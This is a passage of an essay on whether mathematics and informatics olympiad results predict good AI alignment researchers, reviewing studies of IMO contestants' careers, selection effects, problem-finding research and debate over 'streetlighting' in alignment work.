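Chen's defense of contests is not much use to recruiters. He compares an olympiad winner to a world-class ping-pong player, who may be better than average at tennis, though there is no reason to expect her to be world-class at it. It would be odd to tell her fans that table tennis isn't tennis, because nobody said it was. He thinks people criticize olympiads this way because researchers have claimed the word "math" for themselves, which makes "math contests" sound like a lesser form of research. He also thinks olympiads were never meant to produce researchers, and that plenty of other fields need people who can solve hard problems.

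If Chen is right, medallists need not apologise for doing badly at research, but a medal is also a poor reason to hire someone as a researcher. Chen remarks that both sides of the argument agree that contests and research are not so correlated. The commenter who called contests amazingly good predictors would reject that, so these two defenders of contests disagree about how well contest results predict research performance, which is what a recruiter most needs to know.

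Chen's follow-up essay, *Lessons from math olympiads*, is more helpful because he describes what students gain from the long preparation. Students at the highest level usually train with little help from their teachers, so they have to decide what to work on and plan their own training. They learn to persist, but also to abandon a problem they wouldn't solve with another 50 hours. So contestants may get more practice at deciding when to give up than you would guess from the contest itself.

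He also says that contestants learn to be honest about what they understand. At a national junior olympiad in 2011, he attacked a fairly routine inequality with an advanced theorem he didn't really understand, and only later saw which basics he was missing. He now writes out every solution neatly, and often finds while writing that it is wrong.

The most relevant habit for alignment is thinking about things that nobody has defined precisely. Chen's examples include when to try a probabilistic argument, which parts of a problem are natural and which artificial, and how to tell whether you are making progress. No rule answers these questions, and he believes that students who don't think about them solve fewer problems. An alignment researcher needs the same tolerance for vagueness. But Chen's students start with a precise problem, while the researcher with the lying coding agent has to turn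 a vague worry into one, and might get no hint that it is the wrong problem.

### Ability, habits and contacts

People who favour recruiting contest winners tend to conflate three claims that each support a different decision: that contests reveal general ability, that contestants learn useful habits, and that contests supply a ready-made network.

The claim about ability matters most when choosing whom to recruit. A very able person will probably be good at well-scoped alignment tasks, even those that involve little mathematics. How good they will be at choosing problems depends on how closely that skill correlates with general ability. Contest results also become less useful as evidence as a person gets older. For a 17-year-old, they may be the best evidence available. By 27, the same person may have written papers or run experiments, which are better evidence for a recruiter than a medal.

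The claim about habits matters less to an employer than to a teacher deciding whether to send a student interested in alignment to olympiad training. An employer who wants people who check their own work can set a trial task and see who does, without asking where they learned it. Chen is well placed to describe what olympiad training can do, but he can't say how the same students would have turned out if they had spent those years on their own projects.

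The network may explain much of the recruiting, though it isn't evidence of whether medallists are good at alignment. Christiano said SPARC relied heavily on contests to screen applicants partly because its instructors understood the contest community and had credibility there. A small organisation can reach hundreds of gifted students through a few camps and mailing lists, but finding equally gifted students who have never entered a contest takes far more work.

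That convenience has two drawbacks. First, alignment organisations that recruit at olympiads will end up with many olympiad alumni whether or not those people are especially suited to the work, so the presence of medallists in the field is weak evidence for recruiting more of them. Second, recruiting this way narrows the range of views. Chen concedes that the olympiad community tends to isolate itself and to undervalue anything other than hard technical problems. Researchers recruited mainly from that community might be slow to notice when the hard part of an alignment problem is deciding what to ask.

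## What the careers of contest winners show

Chen thinks contest results and research ability are only loosely related, while the commenter on Wiles and Thurston called contests an amazingly good predictor. The best evidence comes from economists who followed IMO contestants well into adulthood, and it partly supports both views.

### Scores and later careers

In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) took all 4,710 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000 and looked them up in a database of mathematics doctorates and in MathSciNet, which records mathematicians' publications and citations. They also noted who had won a Fields Medal or spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians, which is also an honour. Because they started from a list of contestants, they counted people who never did any research as well as those who succeeded.

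They then estimated how later achievements varied with the IMO score, adjusting for the contestant's country and the year of the contest. The adjustment matters because some countries have better universities and some years' problems are harder. Each extra point was associated with a roughly 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics PhD, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. The average contestant scored 16 out of 42, and 22% earned a mathematics PhD.

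Take two contestants from the same country and year, one with 16 points and the other with 26. If the lower scorer has a 22% chance of earning a PhD, the higher scorer has about a 32% chance. The higher scorer can also expect about 30% more publications and a little over 50% more citations, since the percentage gains per point compound. These are substantial differences for ten points, which is less than one and a half problems. But out of 100 such pairs, there would be about 25 in which only the higher scorer earns a PhD, 15 in which only the lower scorer does, and 60 in which both or neither do.

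Even together with country and year, the score accounts for only about 15% of the variation in who earns a PhD and in citations, according to the online appendix by Agarwal and Gaule. For Fields Medals the figure is 0.1%, partly because they are so rare. When only a handful of several thousand people win one, even a very good predictor explains little of the variation in who does.

These figures probably understate how much contest ability matters among students in general. Everyone at the IMO has already beaten nearly everyone else who entered in their country, so the differences in ability among them are fairly small, and luck on just six problems makes those differences harder to measure.

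Each point on the hardest problems, numbers 3 and 6, was associated with a 1.3 percentage point increase in the chance of a PhD, compared with 0.9 for each point on the easier problems. The hard problems may require more of the creativity that research needs, but the difference is small enough that it could be partly chance.

Since most contestants did not become mathematicians, a high score might only predict who goes into mathematics, not who is good at it. To check this, Agarwal and Gaule also compared people with mathematics PhDs. The 145 gold medallists among them had more publications and citations on average than the 520 silver and bronze medallists, who did better than other graduates, even those of the top ten departments. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a PhD graduate from one of those departments. That number is based on very few people, since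 only about 0.2% of the contestants won the medal. The medal also favours those who start early, because mathematicians can't win it after 40. But the pattern was the same for every outcome.

### The same score in a poorer country

Contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics PhD than contestants from rich countries with the same score. They also produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations. A 15-point difference in exam score is associated with about the same difference in the likelihood of earning a PhD.

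Agarwal and Gaule can't say exactly why. Contestants from poorer countries might train harder for the exam, so that the same score reflects less ability, or they might care more about getting into a university than about mathematics. But poorer countries also have weaker universities, and able people there may not be able to afford an academic career. If these obstacles are the main reason, a recruiter who looks only at research records will miss people whose olympiad scores are the best evidence of what they could do.

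The study also measures success only in mathematics. A contestant who left the subject to work on AI safety would appear as someone who published little. When Agarwal and Gaule searched online for the 2,272 medallists, they found 24% working in academic mathematics, 13% elsewhere in academia and 18% in industry. They found no online profile for the rest.

### One in 56, and 87 in 100

Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024), in *Finding Young Einsteins*, matched the winners of 126 major prizes in mathematics, science and engineering between 2010 and 2023 to the participants in five international olympiads. Olympiad participants had won 107 of 2,124 prizes, or about 5%. IMO participants won most of these, and 12.6% of all the prizes in mathematics. About one in 56 IMO gold medallists had won a major prize, compared with one in 862 undergraduates from Caltech, which had the best record of the ten leading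 universities in the comparison.

In a later version, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2025) put the success rate of IMO gold medallists higher, at about 3 in 100. They also found that olympiad medallists win 10% of the most prestigious science prizes.

Yet if IMO participants won 12.6% of the mathematics prizes, about 87% went to people who never took part. Olympiad enthusiasts and sceptics can both find accurate support in these figures, because so few people compete at an olympiad that participants can be overrepresented among prizewinners and still be a small minority of them.

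| Group | People | Later prizewinners | Chance of a prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medallists | 1,000 | 20 | 1 in 50 |
| Other science students | 1,000,000 | 180 | about 1 in 5,600 |

A medallist is more than a hundred times as likely to win a prize as another student, but 90% of the prizes go to people without a medal.

The number a recruiter needs depends on the decision. If two 18-year-olds send applications that are identical except that one lists a gold medal, the recruiter should compare the chances of success with and without the medal, and so should interview the medallist. A recruiter deciding whether to require a medal needs to know how many of the best people don't have one, and on these figures the requirement would exclude most of the best people. It therefore makes sense to invite every medallist to apply and to let everyone else apply too.

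The 87% overstates the share of future prizewinners who will come from outside the olympiads. The United States first sent a team to the IMO in 1974 and China in 1985, so many people who won prizes after 2010 were too old to have taken part. The 87% can also include people with contest skill who never went to the IMO. An American who trained for years but came seventh for a team of six would count, as would one who did brilliantly in the Putnam.

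The weaker results from the informatics olympiad are also relevant to alignment, since so much of the work is programming. Former IOI contestants won only ten of the prizes. Among the top 100 scorers in 2000, 46% later earned a doctorate, compared with 65% for the IMO. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that mathematics contests may draw on a larger pool of students or test more of the ability that science needs. But science prizes are also a poor measure of careers in software. Three members of OpenAI's founding team had competed in olympiads, for example, and science prizes don't recognize founding a company.

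A bigger difficulty with using prizes as evidence about problem finding is that they reward solving known problems as well as finding new ones. Like Wiles, the IMO gold medallist Grigori Perelman is famous for answering someone else's question, the century-old Poincaré conjecture, but a mathematician who opens a new field can win the same prizes. Citations are no better, because people cite a paper for a useful technique as readily as for a good new question.

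These results rule out the view that contest winners are good only at short puzzles, but they are compatible with the view that contest winners are better at answering important questions than at asking them. Agarwal and Gaule did not test this second view. Someone could do so by sorting prizewinners' main achievements into answers to existing questions and new lines of research, then checking whether former contestants account for a larger share of one kind than of the other.

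### Why contest winners can look worse at work

*Berksons paradox* (2015) quotes Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, as saying in a talk that winning programming contests was "actually a negative factor" for doing well in a job there. He suggested that contest winners were used to producing a solution quickly and moving on, while the job rewarded people who went more slowly and made sure things were right. People have repeated the remark ever since, probably because the explanation is satisfying.

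*No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (Furrow, 2017) describes a statistical model that a team at Google built in the mid-2000s to find out which features of the company's employees predicted good performance. Furrow had been engineering lead for Code Jam, Google's programming contest. In the model, participation in programming contests got a negative score. But someone who had won a major international contest got the same label as someone who had lost at a regional one. The features also overlapped, which made the score for any one of them hard to interpret.

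Norvig later withdrew the claim. He wrote in an online discussion that the correlation had appeared in the first small dataset but went away when they collected more data.

Even if the correlation had been real, it would not have meant that Google should avoid contest winners. Suppose 100 people apply to an alignment organisation. Twenty have won contests and twenty have good research judgement. The two are unrelated, so four have both. The organisation hires everyone who has at least one.

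| Group | Good judgement | Poor judgement | Share with good judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winners who applied | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| Other applicants | 16 | 64 | 20% |
| Contest winners hired | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| Others hired | 16 | 0 | 100% |

Among the applicants, winning a contest is unrelated to good judgement. Among the staff, contest winners are much less likely than their colleagues to have good judgement. This is because the 64 applicants with neither a contest win nor good judgement were not hired, so everyone on the staff without a contest win has good judgement. This is a selection effect, a pattern produced by how the members of a group were chosen, and statisticians call this kind Berkson's paradox.

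The effect can even hide a real advantage. Suppose that eight of the 20 contest winners (40%) have good judgement, but only 12 of the other 80 applicants (15%) do. A contest record is then evidence of good judgement in an applicant. But under the same hiring rule, 40% of the contest winners on the staff have good judgement, compared with all 12 of the others.

Real employers weigh several qualities against each other. *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015) simulates such an employer in a world where contest skill and job performance have a slight positive correlation. Among those hired, the correlation stays positive if the employer hires the right people, but turns negative if the employer gives contests too much weight. Reducing that weight makes the correlation positive again. So an employer who finds that contest winners do worse than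 their colleagues should probably give contests less weight, but not a negative one.

Furrow says this is roughly what happened at Google, which relied too much on contests in the early 2000s. Furrow had a physics degree, no experience and a good result in Code Jam, and got an internship there after a single phone interview.

Alignment organisations could easily make the same mistake. A senior researcher might notice that the olympiad medallists on the team have worse research taste than everyone else. If the organisation hired the others for their research taste, that observation could be true of the team and still be no guide to whom to interview next.

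### Early stars and late ones

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is the most prominent recent argument against choosing people by early success. It reviews 19 datasets covering almost 35,000 adult top performers in sport, science, music, chess and other fields, and concludes that early top performance is not a sensible criterion for finding young people who could become world-class. If that is right, recruiting at olympiads is a mistake.

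Their best-known finding is that top young performers and top adult performers are nearly 90% different people. In sport, for example, 18% of athletes who compete internationally as juniors also do so as seniors, and 28% of international seniors had done so as juniors. Only about one person in eight across the two groups combined belongs to both. The figures are similar for the world's top ten chess players under 14 and the adult top ten.

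The arithmetic is the same as with the mathematics prizes. Fewer than 1% of young athletes reach an international junior championship, so most future champions come from the other 99%. But those who do reach one have 49 times the odds of later competing as an international senior that everyone else has. Güllich and colleagues report this figure and say it doesn't conflict with their findings. Still, it makes their advice hard to accept, at least for a programme that can't test everyone. Such a programme has good reason to consider junior championship results, provided it considers other evidence too.

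They also claim that among the very best adults, the most successful had done worse than the others when young. Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had less citation impact early in their careers than nominees who never won. Chess players who reached the world's top three were rated 48 points higher on average as adults than those who peaked at fourth to tenth, but had been 62 points lower at age 14. The chess comparison involves 15 players in one group and nine in the other, so two or three unusual childhoods could change it a lot.

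Selection bias could also produce the pattern. *Selektions bias* (2025), a Danish blog post, quotes the critic Michel Nivard, who argues that early and adult performance are positively related in the population but that looking only at the elite reverses the relationship. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* makes the same argument using simulations and career data from chess and athletics. Positive predictors of performance in the general population can weaken or reverse among world-class adults, depending on who remains in the sample and how narrowly the researcher defines the elite.

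Choosing people purely for their adult achievements would not normally turn a positive relationship negative. Early success would also have to help people into the group in some other way. Nobel nominations might work like this. A scientist who became famous young may get nominated for work that nobody would have noticed from a late starter, so the late starters on the list have to be better. It is hard to say whether this accounts for the whole difference.

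Güllich and colleagues consider whether their results could be a statistical artefact. They discuss the narrow range of performance among elite adults and the tendency of extreme results to be followed by less extreme ones, and argue that neither accounts for a negative relationship. But the kind of selection Nivard describes can produce one, so their argument doesn't answer his objection.

Agarwal and Gaule largely avoid this problem in their IMO study because they chose people for what they did as teenagers, before anyone knew how their careers would go. In that group, people with higher scores tended to have more successful careers, up to and including winning the Fields Medal. Even if the chess and Nobel results are real, they concern the difference between the second-best and the seventh-best player in the world, so they don't address a recruiter's choice between a medallist and an ordinary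 good student.

The review also found that Nobel laureates had studied and worked in more fields outside their own than winners of national science awards had, which could matter for alignment. If breadth really helps, a teenager who spends every weekend on olympiad geometry may be giving up useful experience in other fields. But this comparison is again between two groups of eminent people, so selection could have distorted it.

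### Whether the contest itself helps

Contests might only reveal ability that people already had, or they might build that ability, or give people confidence and help them get into good universities. Which of these is true matters little to a recruiter, but a lot to a funder deciding whether to pay for olympiad training.

Agarwal and Gaule tested part of this by comparing contestants just above and just below the cutoffs for medals. Those just above were about 1 percentage point more likely to earn a PhD, with a standard error of 2.5 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. At the bronze cutoff, medalists were 11 points less likely to earn a PhD, which is probably due to chance, since medals are unlikely to discourage people from pursuing mathematics.

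This is decent evidence that a better medal on a CV doesn't explain the results. It doesn't show what effect training has, because contestants on both sides of a cutoff had already trained. It also can't rule out that reaching the IMO at all helps people. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of Brazil's public-school olympiad in which an honourable mention raised the confidence of the winners and their schoolmates.

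Training affects contest results. *Developing Math Talent Worldwide* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2026) reports an experiment in which randomly chosen students were offered an advanced mathematics course. Those who engaged with it fully gained an estimated 0.66 standard deviations. Among students who went on to the IMO, those who had been offered the course did better on the combinatorics problems. A score therefore partly reflects access to good teaching, so a recruiter should be more impressed by 25 points from someone who had no coach than by the same score from someone with years of coaching. It is too early to know if the course also made anyone a better researcher.

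### No such data for alignment

None of these studies measured work on alignment, and there seems to be no published dataset that links contest scores to it. Starting one would not be very hard, because the IMO and the IOI publish their results by name. Agarwal and colleagues have already matched more than 37,000 olympiad participants to a list of prizewinners, and someone could match contestants to the names on alignment papers in the same way.

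A study should begin with the contestants, so that it includes those who tried alignment and gave it up. Medallists will look impressive beside the general population, so the study should compare them with other people who would have got an interview, which is the comparison a hiring manager needs.

The harder part is deciding what to count as good work. In a preparadigmatic field, citations may mainly reflect which topics are popular, and a streetlighting paper that offers a convenient benchmark could collect hundreds of them. One alternative is to count how often other researchers took up a question that a person was the first to ask. This would take far more work and would miss good questions that everyone ignored, but it would come much closer to measuring problem finding.

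## Whether problem finding is a separate ability

Critics of contests usually assume that finding problems and solving them are different abilities. If they are one ability, a medal is evidence of both, and it matters much less that contestants never choose a question. If they are unrelated, recruiters can't learn from a medal who will ask good questions. Psychologists have tried to measure problem finding since the 1960s, starting with artists.

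### Thirty-one still lifes

In 1964 the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi put 27 objects in a studio, including a bunch of grapes, an antique book, a glass prism and a steel gearshift. Thirty-one art students came in one at a time, and each had an hour to choose some objects, arrange them on an empty table and draw them. Sawyer writes in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* that about half quickly settled on an arrangement and spent the rest of the hour drawing. The others kept picking things up, rearranging them and starting again, some for as long as 50 minutes.

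Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi wanted to measure problem finding before students drew anything, so they scored how many objects each student handled, how much the student explored them, and how unusual the chosen objects were. Judges then rated the drawings. Sawyer describes the judges as art critics, while *Problem finding in art*, a page from the Dutch art school HKU, reports that five professors rated the drawings with no names on them.

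Students who had explored more tended to make more original drawings. *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding and Creativity* (Abdulla, 2016) lists four correlations from the study, ranging from 0.13 to 0.54. Because the study had only 31 students, the true value of even the highest correlation could be anywhere from about 0.23 to 0.75.

The researchers traced 27 of the students five years after the students graduated. Eight of the 11 who had done the least problem finding had left art altogether. According to HKU, about half of all the students had left, which would mean five or six of the other 16. If two of the eight had stayed in art, chance could easily explain the difference, though Sawyer calls the findings decisive.

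In *The Creative Vision* (1976), Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi noted that problem finding alone did not ensure success, since artists also had to earn a living and win recognition. Problem-finding scores may also partly reflect enthusiasm. A student who spends 50 minutes examining a gearshift for a psychologist may care more about art, and so be more likely to stick with it.

A research question can fail in ways that an arrangement of grapes and prisms for a still life cannot, because it can rest on a false assumption, have a known answer or be hopelessly hard. The closest study of scientists that Abdulla describes compared critically acclaimed artists and scientists with merely competent professionals, 80 men in all. The acclaimed men spent a larger share of their time finding the problem. But the study's correlations range from −0.11 to 0.65, and success may have given the acclaimed men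 the freedom to explore.

### Forty studies

*Problem Finding and Creativity* (Abdulla, Paek and colleagues, 2018) combined 40 studies with 6,649 participants, from children to adults. The average correlation between problem finding and creativity was 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.32. This is a fairly weak link. If both follow a bell curve, someone who is above average at one has about a 57% chance of being above average at the other, compared with 50% if there were no link.

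The results varied a lot from study to study. Abdulla's dissertation gives separate averages for different kinds of task:

| Kind of problem-finding task | Average correlation with creativity |
|---|---|
| Writing | 0.36 |
| Art | 0.20 |
| Science and mathematics | 0.16 |
| Social topics and humanities | 0.09 |
| Other | 0.28 |

Abdulla suggests that the link is stronger in writing than in science, where it is 0.16, because writing tasks may involve less well-defined problems. If so, the science figure may not be the most relevant one for alignment, even though alignment is a science. A researcher trying to turn "is this AI system lying to us?" into an experiment may have as much in common with the essay writers as with students who get a science task.

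Creativity and problem solving are also different. In the studies that measured creativity by problem solving, the average correlation with problem finding was 0.20. However, Abdulla included only tasks with many possible answers, which excludes anything like an IMO problem. The data also include a 1978 study of scientific problem solving with correlations of 0.06 and 0.99. The 0.99 is so high that the two scores must have measured nearly the same thing.

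Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation between contest skill and problem finding is 0.2, and that a group of medallists are all three standard deviations above the mean at contest problems. Their average at problem finding would be 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, ahead of about 73% of people. About four in 100 of them would be among the top 1% of problem finders. That is four times the usual rate, but a recruiter who hired 100 such medallists could still expect about 96 of them to be outside the top 1%.

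Unreliable tests make correlations look smaller than they are. If half the variation in scores on each test were noise, the true correlation would be 0.4, and about 11 medallists in 100 would be in the top 1%. But for noise alone to reduce a perfect correlation to 0.2, about 80% of the variation in each test would have to be noise. Unless the tests are that noisy, finding and solving problems are not a single ability.

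### Many problems or good ones

The tests may also measure the wrong thing. Abdulla Alabbasi, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues (2021), in *Which Divergent Thinking Index Is More Associated With Problem Finding Ability?*, asked 90 sixth graders to list as many problems as they could, such as problems with friends or schoolmates. The researchers scored the lists for length, variety and rarity, but didn't ask the students to say which problems were important.

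The children's problem-finding scores correlated at 0.55 to 0.76 with their scores for listing uses of a spoon, a wheel and a toothbrush, but at only 0.14 to 0.31 with their scores for listing what abstract shapes might represent. So the apparent link between problem finding and other abilities depends heavily on how similar the tasks are. A child with plenty of ideas who likes writing will do well at listing both problems and uses for a spoon, but neither task requires judging which problem is worth a year's work.

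An earlier study of 60 undergraduates did separate quantity from quality. Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues report that the students' scores for divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas, correlated at 0.41 with the number of problems they found and at −0.08 with the quality of those problems. This is only one small study, but it fits the worry that a clever newcomer to alignment would have lots of ideas and little sense of which ones mattered.

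Another possibility is that people must be good at solving problems before they can be good at finding them. The psychologist P. K. Arlin proposed this in 1975, after finding no strong problem finders among people who had failed a set of reasoning tasks. If this were true, contests would be a useful first filter. But when other researchers repeated the study two years later, some of the strong problem finders had failed the reasoning tasks.

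### Students who write mathematics problems

In mathematics, researchers can ask the same students to solve problems and to pose new ones. Verschaffel (2007) reports a pilot study in which Chinese fourth graders who were better at solving a realistic problem tended to be better at posing problems. A later study of Chinese primary pupils found correlations between the two skills ranging from 0.13 to 0.80, according to Abdulla's list. A study of trainee mathematics teachers found no statistically significant link between them.

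If one ability underlay both skills, practice at posing problems should probably help with solving them too. Calabrese, Capraro and Thompson (2022), in *The Relationship between Problem Posing and Problem Solving*, found seven articles that examined this, with varied results. But most students have written very few problems, so these studies may mainly measure how people cope with an unfamiliar exercise. People who write olympiad problems are a better test.

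### The people who write contest problems

Schrijvers (2026), in *Invisible Contributors*, identified 135 people who had written IOI tasks, and 66 of them (49%) had competed at the IOI. The first former contestant to write a task did so in 2001. Since 2012, former contestants have written roughly two-thirds or more of each year's tasks. Eight of the 66 had a task in the contest a year after they last competed.

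Some former contestants go on to write contest tasks, which is good evidence that contest training doesn't destroy the ability to find problems. It is weaker evidence that training improves that ability, because organisers deliberately invite alumni, who know how hard a task should be, and most contestants never write one. To find out whether contestants are better at writing tasks than other equally able programmers, we would have to ask both groups to write some.

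Kontorovich and Koichu (2012), in *Feeling of innovation in expert problem posing*, studied one experienced problem writer, Leo. When they gave him a mathematical situation to build problems from, he ignored it and went back to families of problems he already knew, each based on an idea he could vary. He kept checking whether his new problem was really different from the old ones. Kontorovich and Koichu suggest that the wish to feel innovative drove his work.

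In a later study, 26 writers with an average of 25 years' experience described how they came up with particular problems. One remembered a little brother offering four apples. The writer took the biggest. The brother took the second biggest, finished it first and took the third, which left only a very small one. The writer wondered which apple would have been the best first choice.

Suppose the apples weigh 10, 9, 8 and 1, and both children eat at the same speed. A child who starts with the 10 may end up with only 11, but a child who starts with the 8 can be sure of at least 17, whatever the other does. A good contestant would soon work this out. The writer, by contrast, had seen a mathematical question in an annoying memory and generalised it to a game in which two players take turns choosing weights from a set.

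Organising committees sometimes need a problem on a particular topic at a particular level of difficulty. The writers hated producing problems to order. Five said they couldn't do it, and seven complained that the results were poor. Contestants have to solve problems on demand, but a person could be good at finding problems and still do badly when asked to find one by a deadline.

Writing contest problems is real problem finding, but it is easier than problem finding in alignment in that the results can be checked sooner. The writer can solve the problem before submitting it, and a committee can then judge whether it is elegant, new and suitably difficult. Someone who proposes a definition of lying for AI systems may wait years to find out whether it was the right one.

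### Solvers who leave questions behind

Gowers, in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, distinguishes mathematicians who mainly aim to solve problems from those who care more about building and understanding theories. He argues that mathematics needs both. Both kinds also find problems. Erdős, one of his examples of a problem solver, left an enormous number of problems for other people. Atiyah, his main example of a theory builder, said he almost never started with a particular goal, and that interesting questions emerged as he learned and talked to people. Theory builders need problems too. Cook, in *Problem solvers and theory builders*, quotes a passage from *Mathematics without Apologies* which argues that even Grothendieck's theories addressed specific problems with ancient roots.

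One of Erdős's proofs, on the Ramsey problem about friends and strangers, shows how an answer can create new questions. Among 100 people, a coin toss decides whether each pair are friends or strangers. There are about 17.3 trillion ways to choose ten of them. Ten people form 45 pairs, so the chance that a given ten are all friends or all strangers is 2 in 2^45, or about 1 in 17.6 trillion. The average number of such groups is therefore about 0.98. Since the average is below one, some assignment of friendships must produce no such group, so 100 people are not enough to guarantee ten who are all friends or all strangers.

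Gowers says the result is famous mainly because it opened the way for arguments from probability throughout combinatorics, the field that includes Ramsey theory. He also spent many months trying to improve the upper bound in the same problem, which many mathematicians would have considered a puzzle. His reason was that the known proof used only small neighbourhoods of the network of friendships. A better bound seemed to need an argument about the whole network, and nobody had a model for such an argument, so a solution was almost certain to introduce a major new technique. Gowers could judge that the problem was worth solving because he knew in detail where the existing methods failed.

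If this is typical, experience solving hard problems helps people find good ones, at least within the same field. But Gowers was judging a problem that someone had already stated exactly, and alignment researchers often have no exact statement to judge.

### Three hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that finding and solving are separate abilities. The second is that both depend on one general ability and that people differ mainly in their habits, such as whether they ever practise asking questions. The third is a trade-off, in which contest training weakens problem finding. They make different predictions:

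| Hypothesis | Are medallists better at finding problems than the average science student? | Among equally able people, what does more contest training do to problem finding? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate abilities | No | Nothing |
| One general ability, different habits | Yes, especially with some practice | It may leave people short of practice, but they can catch up |
| Trade-off | Perhaps, if they started out able enough | It makes people worse, and the effect lasts |

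The average correlations are positive, which counts against completely separate abilities. They are also small, so how well someone solves problems only weakly predicts how well they find them. The truth could easily lie between the first two hypotheses, with some ability shared and much of it specific to each skill.

The trade-off has the least support, but a positive correlation can't rule it out. Able students may both train more and find better problems, which would hide any harm from the training. The eight people who wrote IOI tasks a year after competing show that the harm isn't universal. None of these studies compared equally able people with different amounts of training.

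The second hypothesis fits the evidence best, provided the shared ability explains only part of the differences between people. It also helps explain why the same people often solve contest problems as teenagers and write them as adults. Art of Problem Solving's *On writing good math problems*, whose author writes nearly all the problems for the Mandelbrot Competition, urges students to produce mathematics as well as consume it. A student who has solved 5,000 problems and written none may be bad at writing them simply because they haven't practiced.

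A medal is therefore weak evidence to a recruiter that someone is good at finding problems. A medallist who has also written problems that a contest accepted is more likely to be good at it, and one who has changed a research group's mind about what to work on is more likely still.

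## Whether alignment lacks good questions or people to answer them

A contest medal is good evidence of problem solving and weak evidence of problem finding, so its value to alignment depends on which skill the field is short of. If the field has a long list of good questions, it needs people who can answer them, and contests are a reasonable place to look. If most of those questions are the wrong ones, more solvers will mostly produce answers the field doesn't need.

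### Alice, Bob and Carol

In December 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that most of the field is streetlighting, which means working on problems because they are easy rather than because they matter. He used three fictional researchers to show how this could happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest.

Alice spends a few months on a hard problem. By the end she understands much better why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves to work on AI governance. Bob spends the same months on an easier problem. He gets modest results, so he carries on, and funders keep paying him. Carol thinks about a hard problem for a few seconds, sees nowhere to start, and flinches away to something easier.

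Some made-up numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones. Each year, 60% of the first group and 10% of the second give up. After three years, about six people are still working on hard problems and 73 on easy ones. A newcomer would probably mistake the easy problems for the field's real questions. The newcomer also might not hear about the 94 who gave up on hard problems, because researchers seldom publish accounts of failed attempts, though some of Wentworth's readers wanted them to start doing so.

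Contest training might not help much here. Alice drops a problem when more hours won't solve it, as Chen says olympiad students learn to do, but Carol's difficulty is different. One reader remarked that textbook problems feel as if they are meant to be solved. Contest problems feel the same way, since even a medallist who was stuck for three hours at the IMO knew there was a solution to find.

Another reader doubted that Carol is realistic, arguing that alignment researchers admire people who point out new difficulties. Someone else replied that a few years earlier people had said almost openly that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to earn a living.

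### The recruits who might help

Wentworth wanted to recruit people with roughly the skill of a physics postdoc. He thought the field had relied too much on university clubs, which brought in fairly ordinary science undergraduates. Someone from MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, replied that only about 20% of its recent participants were undergraduates.

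Wentworth later explained that he had chosen physics postdocs mostly because they know a lot of applied mathematics, although raw intelligence was also necessary. In his view, people usually get started on a hard alignment problem by noticing that it resembles something they already know, and then borrowing the tools that worked there. If he is right, finding problems depends partly on knowledge that the IMO doesn't cover, so his proposal is a weaker argument for hiring IMO medallists than it sounds. An 18-year-old medallist doesn't have that knowledge yet, though one who keeps studying will probably acquire it faster than most people.

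One reader thought the hard parts of alignment require people who can judge for themselves what makes sense, form new concepts and, most of all, stay confused for a long time, and that the field lacks these abilities rather than intelligence or knowledge. Darwin and Einstein went for years without publishable results on their main question, and Einstein needed about ten years to turn an early inkling into a theory. A four-and-a-half-hour exam can't show whether someone could work on a question for that long without results.

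Famous examples like these invite survivorship bias, because we remember the people who changed physics after ten years of confusion and forget those who produced nothing. A second reader wanted the idea to be true but was somewhat sceptical, because everyone they had seen aim for this kind of independence and produce convincing work was also visibly very clever. But this reader conceded that such qualities might be enough for someone moderately clever, and that alignment programmes had not tried very hard to select for them.

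Even if they did, someone would have to pay these people. A funder can't tell whether a researcher who has been confused for five years is confused in a useful way, and so will rank Alice and Bob in the wrong order.

### Whether the easy problems are the wrong ones

Several readers rejected the diagnosis. One compared alignment with the history of language models. For years, researchers from older traditions insisted that neural networks only picked up surface patterns and missed some essential feature of language, so making them bigger was not progress towards real understanding. These researchers underestimated how far bigger networks would go. If alignment is similar, Bob may be doing essential work, and the field needs many more able people like him.

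Wentworth replied that most work in any field is poor, but his complaint was that the poor ideas in alignment are the ones that spread. He suggested asking of any result whether it will still matter once researchers have solved the rest of the problem and several things have changed in ways nobody predicted. His critic answered that popularity had misled people about language models too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and an important paper on the benefits of scale went almost unnoticed. The two largely agree that popularity is a bad guide, but they disagree about which unpopular or unglamorous work will matter.

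One weakness of the comparison is that developers could test whether scale worked by training a larger network, whereas a safety method that passes every test today may still fail on later models. So if Bob is right, the evidence may come too late to guide anyone's hiring.

The people on Wentworth's side, who want to work on the hard parts of alignment, do not agree on what those parts are. One reader pointed out that the published lists of core problems all differ, and that Christiano once listed 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky. Most of the lists must therefore be at least partly wrong. A researcher could spend ten years on a hard problem that is irrelevant, and the reader guessed that such misdirected work had harmed the field about as much as streetlighting.

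A physics PhD student who joined the discussion seemed to be the kind of recruit Wentworth had in mind. The student had solved a series of problems despite starting without enough background, and had persuaded a research institute to keep funding the work. But the student had no ideas for AI research and was happy to run errands for someone who did. The only obvious route into the field was MATS, which the student feared would lead straight to streetlighting.

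The student got conflicting advice. One person said to think about minds and AI from scratch, talk to other physicists, and study the existing field as an anthropologist would study aliens. Others recommended MATS anyway, as a way to hear the arguments for different directions. The student was an able problem solver willing to work for very little, but nobody could offer a question that everyone agreed was worth solving.

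### The diamond in the vault

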